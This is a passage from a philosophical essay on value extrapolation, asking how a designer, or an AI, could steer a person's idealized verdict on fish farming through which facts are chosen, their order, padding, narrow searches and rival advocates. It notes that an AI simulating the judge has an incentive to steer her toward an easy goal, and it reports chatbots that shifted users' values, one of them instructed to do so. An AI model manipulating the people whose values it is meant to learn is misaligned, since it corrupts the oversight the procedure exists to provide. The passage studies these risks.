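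Full information also looks hard to rig. The philosopher David Enoch argues that philosophers who define a person's good by her idealized desires have no good reason within their own theories for idealizing, and do it only to get plausible answers. Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that somebody with that aim would hardly choose full information, since a common complaint about it is that nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want. This is a fair defence of the philosophers, but it works less well for an AI that designs the procedure and can simulate Ana, because the AI might know exactly where full information would lead her when nobody else could check.

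### A lifetime of reading

At 240 words a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, Ana would read 28.8 million words a year, or about 1.44 billion in 50 years.

That is more than it may sound. The last printed edition of the *Encyclopædia Britannica* ran to 32,640 pages. At a generous 1,500 words a page, that is about 49 million words, which Ana could read in under two years. But the encyclopaedia is that short because its editors were so selective, and reading it all would tell Ana only what they chose to print. When the fifteenth edition first appeared in 1974, ten of its volumes held 102,214 short articles, each under 750 words.

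A library is a better stand-in for "everything". Many universities own more than a million books. At 80,000 words each, a million books contain 80 billion words, and Ana would read about 18,000 of the books before she died. Either someone else would have to choose which ones she read, or she would have to choose them without knowing what was in the rest.

We could instead tell her only what bears on fish farming. If a research paper averages 8,000 words, she could read 3,600 papers in a year, which might cover most of what scientists have written about pain in fish. But it is hard to decide where to stop. Card D concerns what would replace farmed fish, which leads to wild fisheries, then to diets and trade, and eventually to jobs in coastal towns. A designer who limits her to "relevant" facts is choosing the pool again, though he may have less freedom than before because he has to defend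 each exclusion.

### A complete set in a chosen order

Suppose the four cards contain everything there is to tell Ana. The designer must show her all of them but may choose the order. If he wants fish farming to end, he shows her A, C, D and B, and her verdict is 4 + 1 − 0.75 − 0.5, or +3.75. If he wants it to continue, he shows her B, D, C and A, and her verdict is −4 − 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5, or −4.5.

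Adding the missing fact increased the steering range from 6, when the pool held three cards, to 8.25. The designer now has two strong negative cards to put first, and the positive cards count for less when they come later. It may be fairer to compare this with the range of 8.5 for a designer who could choose the order and also leave out C or D. On that comparison, requiring him to disclose everything reduces his range by 0.25.

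Disclosure works much better combined with averaging. If the designer has to show all four cards and average over all 24 orders, the result is −0.47, and he cannot change it as long as the wording of the cards and their division into four stay fixed. Neither remedy is much use alone against a determined designer, because disclosure still lets him choose the order of the cards and averaging still lets him choose which cards to show.

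### Unlimited time and memory

Defenders of full information may reply that these problems come from Ana's short life and poor memory, and that an AI could simulate an Ana with neither limitation. She would need about 2,800 years to read the million books at her usual pace, but a simulation running a thousand times faster would finish in under three. If she also remembered the first book as clearly as the last, each of her four cards would count fully. They would add up to −1 in any order, so the steering range would be zero.

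So the reply succeeds in the card example. But the example assumes that each card has a fixed effect and that reading one never changes how Ana interprets another. List's reader also had no trouble with memory, but still accepted or rejected national service depending on which principle came first.

In a 1994 paper, Sobel raised a harder version of the problem. He argued that some lives can be judged only by living them, because no description conveys what they are like. An adviser helping Ana choose among such lives would therefore need to live each one. He also argued that living one life can make a person unfit to judge another. Sobel later recalled an example about first kisses. A person might have any of many first kisses, and a fully informed adviser ought to know what each would be like. After the first few, however, she can no longer experience the next one as someone who has never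 kissed anyone. A better memory would make this worse, because her memory of the earlier kisses spoils the later ones.

*Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell, 2006) gives another illustration, in which an adviser lives through a person's possible lives one after another and remembers them all. If each life includes 1963, the news of President Kennedy's assassination will shock the adviser only the first time.

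Sobel considered a possible solution he called the amnesia model. The adviser lives each life in turn, forgetting it completely before she starts the next. After the last one, she regains all her memories and compares the lives. This is a clever way to deal with order, because she experiences every life as if it were her first. Applied to Ana's cards, the model would let each card count fully.

He raised two objections to it. One is that remembering a life is different from living it. When the amnesia lifts, the adviser recalls each life from a point of view shaped by thousands of others, which may be so far from the one she had while living it that she can no longer judge what the life was worth. The other is that the process might drive her insane. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for them would go mad, in which case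 no suitable adviser exists.

The first of these seems more serious for a neutral procedure. Amnesia keeps the lives from affecting one another while she lives them, but she still has to compare them at the end. She can hardly attend to thousands of remembered lives at once, and the life she recalls first may affect how she regards the others. The designer could let her memories return in a random order, or repeat the comparison many times, but he would be relying on the methods in the previous section.

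Campbell thinks the amnesia model can be made to work for a narrower purpose. His adviser reports only which of two lives felt better from the inside, not which she would want. She may re-enter either life as often as she likes, with her memory of other lives suspended each time. She compares every pair, giving two points to the life that felt better, or one to each if she cannot tell them apart. The points rank the lives even when she cannot separate X from Y, or Y from Z, but is sure that X felt better than Z. X then scores three, Y two and Z one.

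Campbell expects different advisers to produce much the same ranking, because how good an experience felt is already settled and they only have to report it. On this view, how they are informed hardly matters, as long as they have the experiences and can compare them. But he gets this agreement by asking which life would be most satisfying, whereas value extrapolation is meant to find out what the person would want. He accepts that the most satisfying life open to somebody might be a serial killer's, and that she might not want it even if she knew this. Ana's question is even further from his, because she is asking what society should do about fish farms, and most of the consequences will fall on others.

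### Whether the informed mind is still hers

Another problem is that the simulated Ana who has read for 2,800 years may no longer be a good guide to what Ana wants. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the attraction of a "birds-eye point of view", from which someone could take in everything she would see and feel in each of her possible lives. Rosati argues that nobody could occupy this point of view and still be in a position to choose.

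In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) contrasts two choices. Someone deciding between licorice and peach ice cream keeps the same tastes whichever she picks. But someone deciding whether to be attentive to other people's feelings or deliberately obtuse about them is deciding what sort of person to become. To appreciate either life fully, she needs sensitivities that would spoil the other. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely from one to the other that she might have no character of her own left to prefer either.

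Rosati's second argument is about authority. What is good for a person has to connect with something she cares about, and she may not care what her adviser wants. The adviser needs empathy to know how it hurts the person's friends when she points out their faults. If the person has no empathy herself, she may be as unmoved by the adviser's wishes as someone who hates chocolate would be on hearing that an imaginary version of her loves it.

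Murphy quotes Sobel's related point that the limits full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Ana cares about particular people and places partly because she has known so few. We can't assume that an Ana who had lived everywhere would be better informed but still value the same things.

The ordinary examples that make full information attractive don't have this problem. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, says that his wish to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard would diminish if he learned that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. Learning that one fact corrects his plan and plainly leaves him the same person. Loeb doubts that we can go from such cases to knowing everything. He points out that a person might need lifetimes to learn enough. Campbell reports his further point that going over experiences repeatedly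 could leave her bored, bitter or indifferent. Each improvement we imagine to prevent this, such as making her mind immune to boredom, makes the mind less like hers.

The designer also has to decide how to convey the facts. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy calls for representing them vividly, but Velleman (1988) objects that the same fact can be represented vividly in more than one way. The death rate on a fish farm could be presented to Ana as a film of dead fish being lifted from a net, a graph on which one fish dies every few seconds, or an account by a farmer who has lost half her stock. All three are vivid and accurate, but they may move Ana by different amounts or even in different directions.

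Campbell quotes a passage in which Velleman takes this further. Nobody can know everything, so a person who did would need a different psychology, and many different alterations would do. People altered in different ways may want different things. If so, there is no single answer to what a person would want if she knew everything, because the answer depends on which alteration someone picks. This is a remaining choice in the strict sense, even when the pool contains every truth.

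Nobody knows how much designers could achieve this way. Psychologists long assumed that vivid information persuades people more than dull information, but later research has generally failed to find this. Replacing every graph with a film might therefore achieve less than a designer hoped. However, most of this research concerns brief messages, and altering someone's whole psychology is a much larger intervention than changing the format of information.

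### What defenders can say

Yudkowsky replies to Sobel that a person can judge a life without taking on the motives it would instil. He imagines himself addicted to heroin. A fully informed Yudkowsky would know that the addict would think taking heroin was an excellent idea, but he does not want the addict's craving to count as a reason to give him heroin. He would have the AI work out how he would judge the experiences in each possible life by his present values. Those values include views about acquiring new desires and having them satisfied, so a life with new interests could still score well.

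This would remove the need for amnesia, since whatever does the judging never lives the lives and has nothing to forget. It would also remove much of the designer's power over order, because he could no longer change Ana's concerns by educating her in the right sequence. Yudkowsky admits that his suggestion moves Sobel's objection more than it answers it, because he would still have to work out how to model someone's concern for her future selves without simply adopting their urges. He also has no good account of how something could judge conscious experiences without being conscious itself.

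Fred the hunter-gatherer needed new concerns as well as new facts, so if only his present values count, much of his education is wasted. If new concerns count when they come from learning but not when they come from something like heroin, somebody has to decide which experiences are learning. Most people would agree about heroin, but they might disagree about whether a month of films from fish farms is education or conditioning.

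A similar move helps with another of Sobel's objections, that an adviser who has known perfection might think the ordinary person better off dead. She might see the person's life as we would see our own after a severe brain injury, and judge it by how far it had fallen. Yudkowsky attributes this to people typically feeling a loss two to two and a half times as strongly as an equal gain. An AI that converted such comparisons into judgments about the outcomes themselves would not treat an ordinary life as a terrible loss. That seems right, though the designer would also have to specify the conversion.

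In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu responds to Rosati's argument about authority by arguing that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. Someone who lacks empathy may still wish she had it, and then the advice of an empathetic version of herself connects with something she cares about. This answers Rosati for people who have such ideals, but it gives someone who is content to be obtuse no reason to listen to that advice.

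Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that trying to imagine an all-knowing adviser leads to vexing problems, not that such an adviser is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only to theories that require a person to know everything. She might accept a theory that required a person to know everything they are capable of knowing. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, and that David Lewis required only that they imagine their options accurately.

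These weaker standards suit real people better, but they again leave room for someone to select which information the person gets. Ana can read any of the million books but not all of them, so "all she is capable of knowing" describes many different Anas, depending on which books she reads. Williams's standard would allow a designer to hide card D if she has never thought about what would replace farmed fish, because she then has no false belief about it.

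Sobel offers a way to choose among the conditions. He believes that informed-desire accounts of well-being are still the best available, and that the purpose of the information is to show a person what an option would really be like. If she wants it only because she has the wrong idea of it, then in a sense she doesn't want that option at all. He compares this to a careful ice cream test, in which the taster cleans her palate between flavours and the organisers vary the order, without anyone knowing in advance which flavour ought to win. The designer can likewise include a fact because it shows what the option would be like, without considering which verdict it favours. This standard works best when the option is an experience the person would have herself. To judge a ban on fish farming, Ana would need to know what it would be like for the farmer, the diner and possibly the fish, and Sobel's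 standard doesn't determine how much attention she should give each.

### Full disclosure in practice

Governments have tried a modest form of telling people everything by requiring lenders, doctors and websites to disclose the facts a customer might need and leaving the decision to her. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that this mostly fails. People don't read the disclosures, often can't understand them, and face so many that reading one properly means neglecting others. Lawmakers tend to respond to a failure by requiring more disclosure. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think people usually want advice more than data, but an adviser who summarizes the data has to decide what to leave out.

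The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007) that consent can never be fully specific, because any description of a treatment could include more detail. They also point out that people consent to something under a description, so a patient may agree to an operation described one way and refuse the same operation described another way, even if both descriptions are true. A surgeon therefore cannot fulfill her duty to inform by saying everything, and has to judge which details the patient needs.

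People can miss a fact even when it is disclosed to them. In an experiment, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked students to sign up for a made-up social network whose terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Almost all the students missed the clause. This doesn't show that people would be as careless about everything, since joining a website seems a small matter and people have learned that such terms rarely affect them. The experiment also didn't compare long terms with short ones, so we can't tell from it how much of the neglect was due to length.

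A long disclosure can, however, help someone hide a fact. In *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (2018), the economist Petra Persson models a firm that must disclose its terms to a consumer with limited attention. The firm may deliberately give her too much information so that she overlooks the part that would cost it money. It may also make the product more complicated. Competition does not necessarily help, because several firms competing for her attention can together overload her.

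In the card example, suppose the designer must show Ana all four cards but may add ten other true cards that don't move her, such as the dimensions of nets or the Latin names of fish. If he wants fish farming to end, he shows her A and C, then the ten dull cards, then D and B. By the time she reaches D, it counts for less than a thousandth of what it would have at the start, and her verdict is almost exactly +5. A designer with the opposite aim begins with B and D and gets almost −5.5. These verdicts are nearly the same as if the first designer had shown her only A and C, and the second only B and D. The steering range has grown from 8.25 to about 10.5.

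The trick depends on the dull cards using up her attention, so it would fail if she recognised them as padding and skipped them. Averaging over orders would also protect her to some extent. With fourteen cards her average verdict is about −0.14, weaker than the −0.47 she reaches without the padding but still negative. Persson instead suggests regulating the format of a disclosure as well as its content. A rule might require the designer to put A, B, C and D on the first page. It would then matter who wrote the rule, because being on the first page counts for much more than being in the pool.

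Even a disclosure that people notice may not work as intended. Suppose a financial adviser tells a client that she will receive a bonus if he invests in the fund she recommends. He may trust her advice less and yet feel more pressure to follow it, perhaps because he now knows that refusing would deny her the bonus. Researchers have found that this pressure falls when the disclosure comes from someone else, and when the client can decide in private or change his mind later. A designer who wanted to tell Ana about his own hopes for fish farming would do better to have a third party tell her, and to let her decide in private.

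Making everything available is therefore a different aim from making sure Ana notices everything. The first is achievable, or nearly so, and it does some good even if she reads very little. A journalist or a rival may find card D on page 9,000 and tell her about it, and a designer who knows this has a reason not to rely on burying it. Ana can also search an open archive herself, though what she finds will depend on what she thinks to look for.

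The second aim cannot be met when there is more material than Ana can attend to, because each fact she notices leaves less time for the others. A designer can promise it only for a short list, and others can check whether he kept the promise by asking Ana afterward to explain each item in her own words. When the list is drawn from a longer archive, what she learns depends more on who chose the items.

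## Letting the person direct the inquiry

Ana could choose for herself which facts she reads. She would ask whatever she wanted to know about fish farming, follow up the answers that interested her, and stop when she had heard enough. The designer would supply an archive, or something that can answer questions, and would not need to decide which facts are relevant or which should come first.

Letting the person direct the inquiry saves time, because her questions show what her verdict depends on. If she would support a phase-out only if fish suffer, she can go straight to the evidence on suffering and skip the material on nets. This approach also seems to respect her autonomy. When her questions lead her to a new view, they do so through things she already cared about, and she can usually explain why she asked them. She would also have less to complain about afterward than if someone else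 had picked the facts for her, although influence that people choose for themselves can sometimes be manipulation.

### Christiano's simulated thinker

*A formalization of indirect normativity*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012), proposes an extreme version of this idea. It defines a goal for an AI by describing a person who works out, alone, what the goal should be. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for giving an AI a way to find out what is valuable instead of a list of valuable things. Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, his was the first precise goal anyone had written down that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, but he did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

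The definition has two parts, H and T. H is a mathematical description of one person's brain, fitted to measurements of it, and T is an imaginary computer with unlimited power. That person sits down at T and can run any program she likes. When she has finished thinking, which might take her centuries, she outputs a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible. She can use T to simulate the AI and base the number on how it behaves, so to get a high number, the AI has to behave as she thinks it should. Nobody needs to run this process, because the AI only has to reason about what she would probably output, as a mathematician can reason about a number too large to calculate.

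Christiano summarised the proposal and answered critics on the forum LessWrong, in *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*. One critic compared it to kidnapping someone, putting him in a box and telling him to spend his life on a moral question, and said he might become resentful or mentally ill and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with an unlimited computer would soon build an extremely pleasant place to work. She could also create colleagues by copying herself, emulating other people, or reconstructing people from simulations of worlds like Earth.

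If Ana were this person, she would choose her surroundings, her company, what to study and in what order, how long to go on, and what to output. The builder of the environment could not steer her by arranging the information she sees.

But he would still choose Ana rather than somebody else. He needs a standard for who is good enough, since one commenter thought a village fool would fail at the task. He also chooses the day he measures her brain, and she might begin differently if she had watched a film about fish farms that morning. Then he has to decide which parts of her to model. A blog post, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), uses hunger as an example. Hungry people think less clearly and are less charitable, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but knowing what hunger is like may be part of why people care about others. The post also objects that the proposal replaces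 the question of what is right and wrong with how long to run the simulation, though it grants that the person's views might settle given enough time.

Some of the builder's choices look harmless, such as the rule for what happens if Ana accidentally starts a program that never ends. Christiano suggested a safety net that would stop anything that ran for more than, say, a million years, but he wanted her to be able to run even longer programs eventually, and he said that no safety net could be complete. It's hard to see how this rule would push her towards one view of fish farming. The choice of whether the simulation takes input from the AI matters more, because the AI has an incentive to steer her towards a goal that is easy to achieve. One answer in the discussion was that the simulation should take no input from the AI, at least until the people inside it are capable enough to let it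 in safely.

Ana's own early choices could matter as much as any of these. A critic pointed out that she has to build her world from scratch, so her first decisions will affect later ones and the process may be chaotic. Another thought it far too hard for one person to organise a society of copies while keeping both her values and theirs from drifting. Christiano agreed that her values might change. One of the first things she would realise is that she is in a hypothetical situation, and this might change her view of how much hypothetical people matter.

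A question like Ana's is also hard to answer because the computer starts out empty. She has only what she knew on the day of the scan and whatever she can calculate. She cannot calculate how a trout reacts to injury without simulating a world that has trout in it, and one commenter objected that no moral person would run a simulated Earth, because it would contain so much suffering. The builder could load a library onto the computer instead, but then he would be choosing what information she can draw on.

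### How a leaning shapes the search

Christiano's proposal simulates the whole person. *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a discussion of a rival proposal, objects that the simulation would therefore include her status-seeking and other biases. One bias that matters when a person directs her own inquiry is the tendency to look first for what she already agrees with.

*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart et al., 2009) is a meta-analysis of 91 studies with nearly 8,000 participants. Participants chose between information that supported their attitudes, beliefs or past choices ("congenial" information) and information that challenged them. They preferred congenial information by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.36), choosing it roughly two times in three. The preference was stronger among closed-minded people and on matters close to participants'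 values. It reversed when uncongenial information would help them with something they were trying to do.

In most studies of this kind, people see a list of everything available and pick several items at once, whereas someone who asks questions chooses one item at a time. Eva Jonas and colleagues compared the two in *Confirmation Bias in Sequential Information Search After Preliminary Decisions* (2001) and found a stronger preference for supporting information when people chose and read items one by one. Their later experiments suggest that choosing this way repeatedly draws people's attention to the decision they have already made, which strengthens their commitment to it. So the average from the meta-analysis may understate the problem for Ana.

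People who choose their own sources can miss information that would change their views. In September 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, $15 an hour to watch its rival CNN for part of each week. These viewers could have watched CNN for free at any time but had not chosen to. They learned about events that Fox had covered less, and some of their political views shifted.

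Suppose Ana can see what each of the four cards is about and reads them from most to least agreeable. If she leans towards a phase-out at first, she reads A, C, D and B and ends at +3.75. If she leans the other way, she reads B, D, C and A and ends at −4.5. Two rival designers who had to show her every card would have chosen these same orders. If she also stops after the agreeable cards, she ends at +5 or −5.5.

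Real people choose less consistently than this. Suppose Ana takes a congenial card two times in three whenever both kinds are left, and within each kind still takes the one she likes better. Her verdict then averages about +1.5 if she leans in favour and −2.4 if she leans against. The gap falls from 8.25 to about 3.8, but she still tends to finish on the side where she started.

This seems to be a fault. Ana's sympathy for fish may be part of her values and so ought to affect her verdict, but here it counts twice, once as a reason and again as a filter on the other reasons. The sympathy may also not be settled. If it came from a headline she saw that morning, it has little more authority than a random shuffle. If it came from a picture that the designer put on the opening page of the archive, he has regained the full steering range of 8.25 without changing the order.

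A leaning also changes how people interpret what they find. Edward Russo and colleagues, in *The Distortion of Information During Decisions* (1996), asked people to choose between two options described one attribute at a time. After each attribute, participants rated which option it favoured and said which option was ahead. They tended to see each new attribute as favouring whichever option was already ahead, even when people not making the choice saw it as neutral. The experimenters set the order, so an early lead could grow even when participants did not select their own evidence.

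Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon found something similar in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (1999). Their participants first gave opinions on several separate points, such as whether an electronic message board is more like a newspaper or a telephone network. Later they decided a libel case that involved all these points. By the time they reached a verdict, their opinions had moved to support it, even on points that were unrelated to one another. When asked to recall their original opinions, participants remembered them as closer to their new ones than they had been.

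This undermines the earlier defence of giving the simulated Ana perfect memory, which in the card example made her end at −1 whatever the order. Suppose she remembers every card, but the value she gives each card after the first shifts by one point towards the side that is ahead when she reads it. If she reads A, C, D and B, she counts them as 4, 3, −2 and −3 and ends at +2. If she reads B, D, C and A, she counts them as −4, −4, 1 and 3 and ends at −4. Her two verdicts differ by 6 points even though she reads and remembers every card both times.

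### Narrow questions and missing ones

Even someone who wants to be fair may ask a question that allows only one kind of answer. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The Narrow Search Effect and How Broadening Search Promotes Belief Updating*, distinguish this problem, which begins with the user's own query, from the better-known worry that search engines tailor their results to the user. Someone who suspects that caffeine is bad for her may search for "caffeine health risks", and a search engine that works perfectly will return a page of risks, just as it would have returned benefits if she had searched for those. Both sets of results may be accurate, but neither gives her much chance to change her mind.

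Leung and Urminsky report 21 studies with a total of 9,906 participants. People tended to word their searches to fit what they already believed, and the narrow results then limited how far they updated those beliefs. In one study the effect extended to choices with real consequences. Prompting people to think about how their search terms might have affected what they found helped them correct for the effect only a little.

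Changing the results worked better. Leung and Urminsky built search engine and AI chatbot interfaces that gave broader answers than users had asked for, and users updated their beliefs more. According to Scientific American, it also helped to alternate results from the user's own terms with results from broader ones, and participants rated the broader results as just as useful and relevant as the usual ones. This is some evidence against the worry that broader results override people's choices, since we would expect people who wanted only the narrow answer to find the extra material irrelevant.

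If Ana asks how fish suffer on farms, she gets cards A and C and ends at +5. If she asks why people need fish farms, she gets B and D and ends at −5.5. Suppose the search engine instead alternates the cards she asked for with the ones her question missed, strongest first. The first question then gives her A, B, C and D, and she ends at about +2.1. The second gives her B, A, D and C, and she ends at −2.5. The gap between her two end points shrinks from 10.5 to about 4.6, but the side she ends on still depends on her question.

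Broader results help only when someone has asked a question. If it has never occurred to Ana that something would have to replace farmed fish, she won't ask for card D or feel that anything is missing. Knowing more reduces this problem, but the procedure is supposed to supply that knowledge. For their 1979 paper, *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough to Know What Is Not Known*, Naomi Miyake and Donald Norman had people learn to use a computer text editor from either an easy manual or a hard one, and counted their questions. Beginners asked more questions than people with some training when the manual was easy, but fewer when it was hard.

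Fred the hunter-gatherer could not begin an inquiry into the code of a benevolent AI. Someone would have to teach him enough to ask sensible questions, and by then the teacher would have chosen much of what he knew.

Christiano's thinker has a better chance because she could have her computer list every possible question. But she would then need a way to decide which ones deserved her attention, as she did with the million books.

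### The answerer's selection

Even when a person chooses the questions, whoever answers them chooses which facts to include. If Ana asks whether fish feel pain, a short reply might describe how injured fish behave, how painkillers change that behaviour, or why some scientists remain doubtful, but it will have to leave most of this out. The reply may also influence what she asks next, depending on whether it mentions death rates or fishing villages. Her questions do limit what a biased answerer can do, because he has to stay on the subject.

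Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether this matters when the answers come from a large language model that is not supposed to push anyone. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, taken from Reddit posts. In one, a person has been offered a better-paid, more senior job in another city, but his partner likes the city where they live. Each participant completed three rounds, each with a different dilemma, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values after writing advice.

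The first and third rounds involved no AI. In the second, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to advocate any values, recommend an action or settle the dilemma. The other 50 participants read a fixed text of about 350 words, put together from the three models' output, which restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

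The main measure compared personal values, such as achievement and independence, with social ones, such as tradition and concern for others. People who talked to a model shifted towards personal values by between 0.31 and 0.43 points more than people who read the fixed text, on a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6 (d = 0.37 to 0.51). The direction was much the same for all three models. People shifted mostly because they gave more importance to their own success and status, and their raw ratings of concern for others hardly changed. By the third round, the differences from those who read the fixed text were close to zero.

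People who could ask their own questions changed their views more than people who could not, even though the model was instructed not to steer them. Their questions also seem to have had little effect on what they heard. When the same model replied to different people about the same dilemma, the average similarity in meaning between its replies was 0.88 to 0.90, where 1 is the maximum, compared with only 0.49 to 0.56 between the people's own messages. Some similarity between the replies is expected, since they were all about one dilemma and every conversation began with the same scripted question about the main things to weigh. But the result suggests that participants directed the inquiry less than they may have thought.

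Talking to a model took several minutes longer than reading the text, so we can't tell how much of the shift came from the conversation and how much from the extra time. The models could also raise considerations that the fixed text left out. The number of words people received did not predict how far they shifted, which is some evidence that quantity alone doesn't explain the shift. Rahman and colleagues did not score which course of action people recommended, so we don't know whether any verdicts changed. For value extrapolation, a shift that fades by the next task could still matter if the designer records the verdict at the end of the conversation.

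Participants rated all three models favourably, and their ratings did not predict how far their values had moved. A designer therefore could not rely on Ana to notice an answerer's influence on her, or detect it by asking whether she had liked the answerer. More deliberate influence may last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five minutes with a chatbot instructed to shift moral judgments changed them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

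Perhaps the assistant should ask the questions and leave the answers to the person. In *Thinking Assistants*, Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni (2023) asked 80 people whether professional success or work-life balance would matter more to them over the next five years. One group wrote down their thoughts alone. A second talked to an assistant that only asked questions, a third to one that only gave information and advice, and a fourth to one that did both. Raters who did not know who was in which group judged that people in the fourth group reflected the most.

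The study was fairly small, with about 20 people in each group, and it measured how much people reflected, not whether they would have reached the same conclusion by another route. Its result also raises a problem for the view that selection should be left to the person, because the most helpful assistant had information its user lacked and used it to decide what to ask. The question "What would you miss most if you changed jobs?" contains no facts, but it directs attention to what the person would lose. When Park and colleagues released an assistant of this kind to help students choose a research career, most users treated it as a tool for answering their questions. Those who continued to do so engaged with it about half as much as those who let it question them.

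### Repairs and the choices they add

One repair is to show Ana a map of topics before she begins, so that she doesn't have to think of card D herself if it is on the map. She could also pick several topics at once, which the results of Jonas and colleagues suggest would make her choices less one-sided than picking one at a time. But someone has to choose what goes on the map, and a map can make it harder to notice topics that were left out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. They removed whole branches, such as faults in the battery, and asked people how often the cause would be something not on the diagram. People's estimates rose much less than they should have, and experienced mechanics made the same mistake. If the designer left D off the map, Ana might be more confident that she had covered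 everything than if she had no map.

The system could also run the opposite of each query and show both sets of results. This would probably work better than only suggesting the opposite query, since prompting people to correct for their own narrow searches did little. It works well for caffeine, where risks and benefits are natural opposites. But the opposite of "do fish feel pain" might be "evidence that fish don't feel pain", which would give Ana a second view of card A and nothing about the people who make their living from fish farming. It might instead be "benefits of fish farming", which would give her card B. Whoever writes the rule for finding opposites decides which of these she sees. A rule written before anyone knows what Ana will ask is harder to bias towards a particular verdict than one applied as she goes along, though the designer could still test it on likely questions first.

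A person might also be able to rewind and start somewhere else. Ana can't do this, because she would remember her first reading, but a simulated Ana could return to an earlier state and begin again from the opposite leaning. Her two verdicts of +3.75 and −4.5 average −0.375, which is close to the −0.47 she would get by averaging over all 24 orders. Two well-chosen starting points can therefore give an average close to that of a much larger sample. As with sampled orders, the designer would have to fix in advance the number of restarts and the rule for combining the results. Choosing the starting points is easy only when a question has two sides, and an inquiry into what career to follow could start in dozens of places.

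However, restarting doesn't make up for a question that Ana never thinks of. If card D does not occur to her from either starting point, she reads A, C and B in one run and B, C and A in the other. Her verdicts of +4 and −2 average +1, so she favours the phase-out, but she would oppose it if she had also read D. More restarts would not reveal this, but someone who wanted fish farming to continue would gladly tell her about D.

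## Opposing advocates who may say only true things

In this procedure, Ana hears two advocates. One gains when her verdict moves towards a phase-out of fish farming, and the other gains when it moves away. Neither may say anything false, and each may point out what the other left out. The advocate who wants fish farming to continue therefore has a strong reason to tell Ana about card D. The designer relies on the advocates' opposing interests, so he doesn't have to find a fair person to choose the facts.

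British and American courts use roughly this procedure. Their trials are adversarial, meaning that lawyers for each side gather and present the evidence, whereas in an inquisitorial trial a judge or official investigates on everyone's behalf. Economists have studied when such contests should reveal the facts. Most of their results concern a listener who wants to know something definite, such as whether a product is any good, so applying them to what a person values requires some care.

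### Why one interested party might tell all

In the simplest theory, a single advocate is enough to inform the listener. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) describes a salesman who knows more about his product than the buyer and earns more commission the more she buys. He can withhold information but can't lie, because she can check what he tells her. She can also tell when he is withholding something.

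Suppose the product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 10, and the buyer thinks each equally likely. If the salesman says nothing, she might at first assume the average, 5.5. Any salesman whose product rates 6 or more would then do better to prove it. Once she realises this, she will infer from silence that the rating is 5 or less, which averages 3, so a salesman with a 4 or a 5 will speak up too. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then to a 2. Only a salesman with a 1 gains nothing by speaking, so the buyer can infer from silence that the rating is 1. Milgrom proves the general result that a salesman facing a sufficiently suspicious buyer will disclose everything relevant.

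Real listeners are less suspicious than the argument assumes. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) describes a laboratory experiment in which people played a simple version of this game. Senders tended to withhold unfavourable information, and receivers were not suspicious enough when they did. The argument also fails if the listener can't tell that there is anything to disclose. An advocate who never mentions what would replace farmed fish may be hiding card D, or he may never have looked into it.

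Limited attention weakens the argument even for an ideal listener. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the salesman has many facts but the buyer can take in only a few, so he shows her the most favourable ones. She isn't fooled, because she assumes the rest are no better than the worst he showed her, but she never learns what they are. If Ana had time for only two of her four cards, an advocate for a phase-out would show her A and C, and even a suspicious Ana could only guess at B and D.

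### What a second advocate adds

A rival can get information disclosed, as the listener's suspicion does in Milgrom's model. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, consider a listener who learns only what somebody tells her and draws no conclusion from silence. Ana in the card example is such a listener, because a missing card has no effect on her. If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition between them can reduce or even remove the listener's need to be suspicious or to know the subject already. An advocate for fish farming will show Ana D because his opponent would rather she didn't see it. The designer could keep D from her when he chose the pool, but he can't do so here.

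Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition between advocates is not generally enough for a listener who is unsophisticated or poorly informed. Whatever the facts are, at least one advocate must want them known, because a fact that embarrasses both may never come out.

The advocates also have to find the facts. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask whether two advocates will search harder than one neutral investigator when the employer can't observe their effort and can reward them only based on her decision. In the model, as described in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), there may be a good reason to change a policy in one direction and, independently, a good reason to change it in the other. If the employer receives evidence for only one of these reasons, she changes the policy in that direction. If she receives evidence for both or neither, she leaves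 it alone.

To see why this favours advocates, suppose that each search costs 1 unit and finds evidence 40% of the time. An advocate wins if his own search succeeds and his opponent's fails, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so a prize of about 4.2 units makes searching worthwhile. Now suppose that a single investigator receives a prize whenever the policy changes. Searching on one side gives her a 40% chance of the prize, and searching on both gives her only 48%, because the policy stays the same if she finds evidence on both sides. The second search adds 8 percentage points, so she would need a prize of at least 12.5 units to make it worthwhile. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no prize would be large enough.

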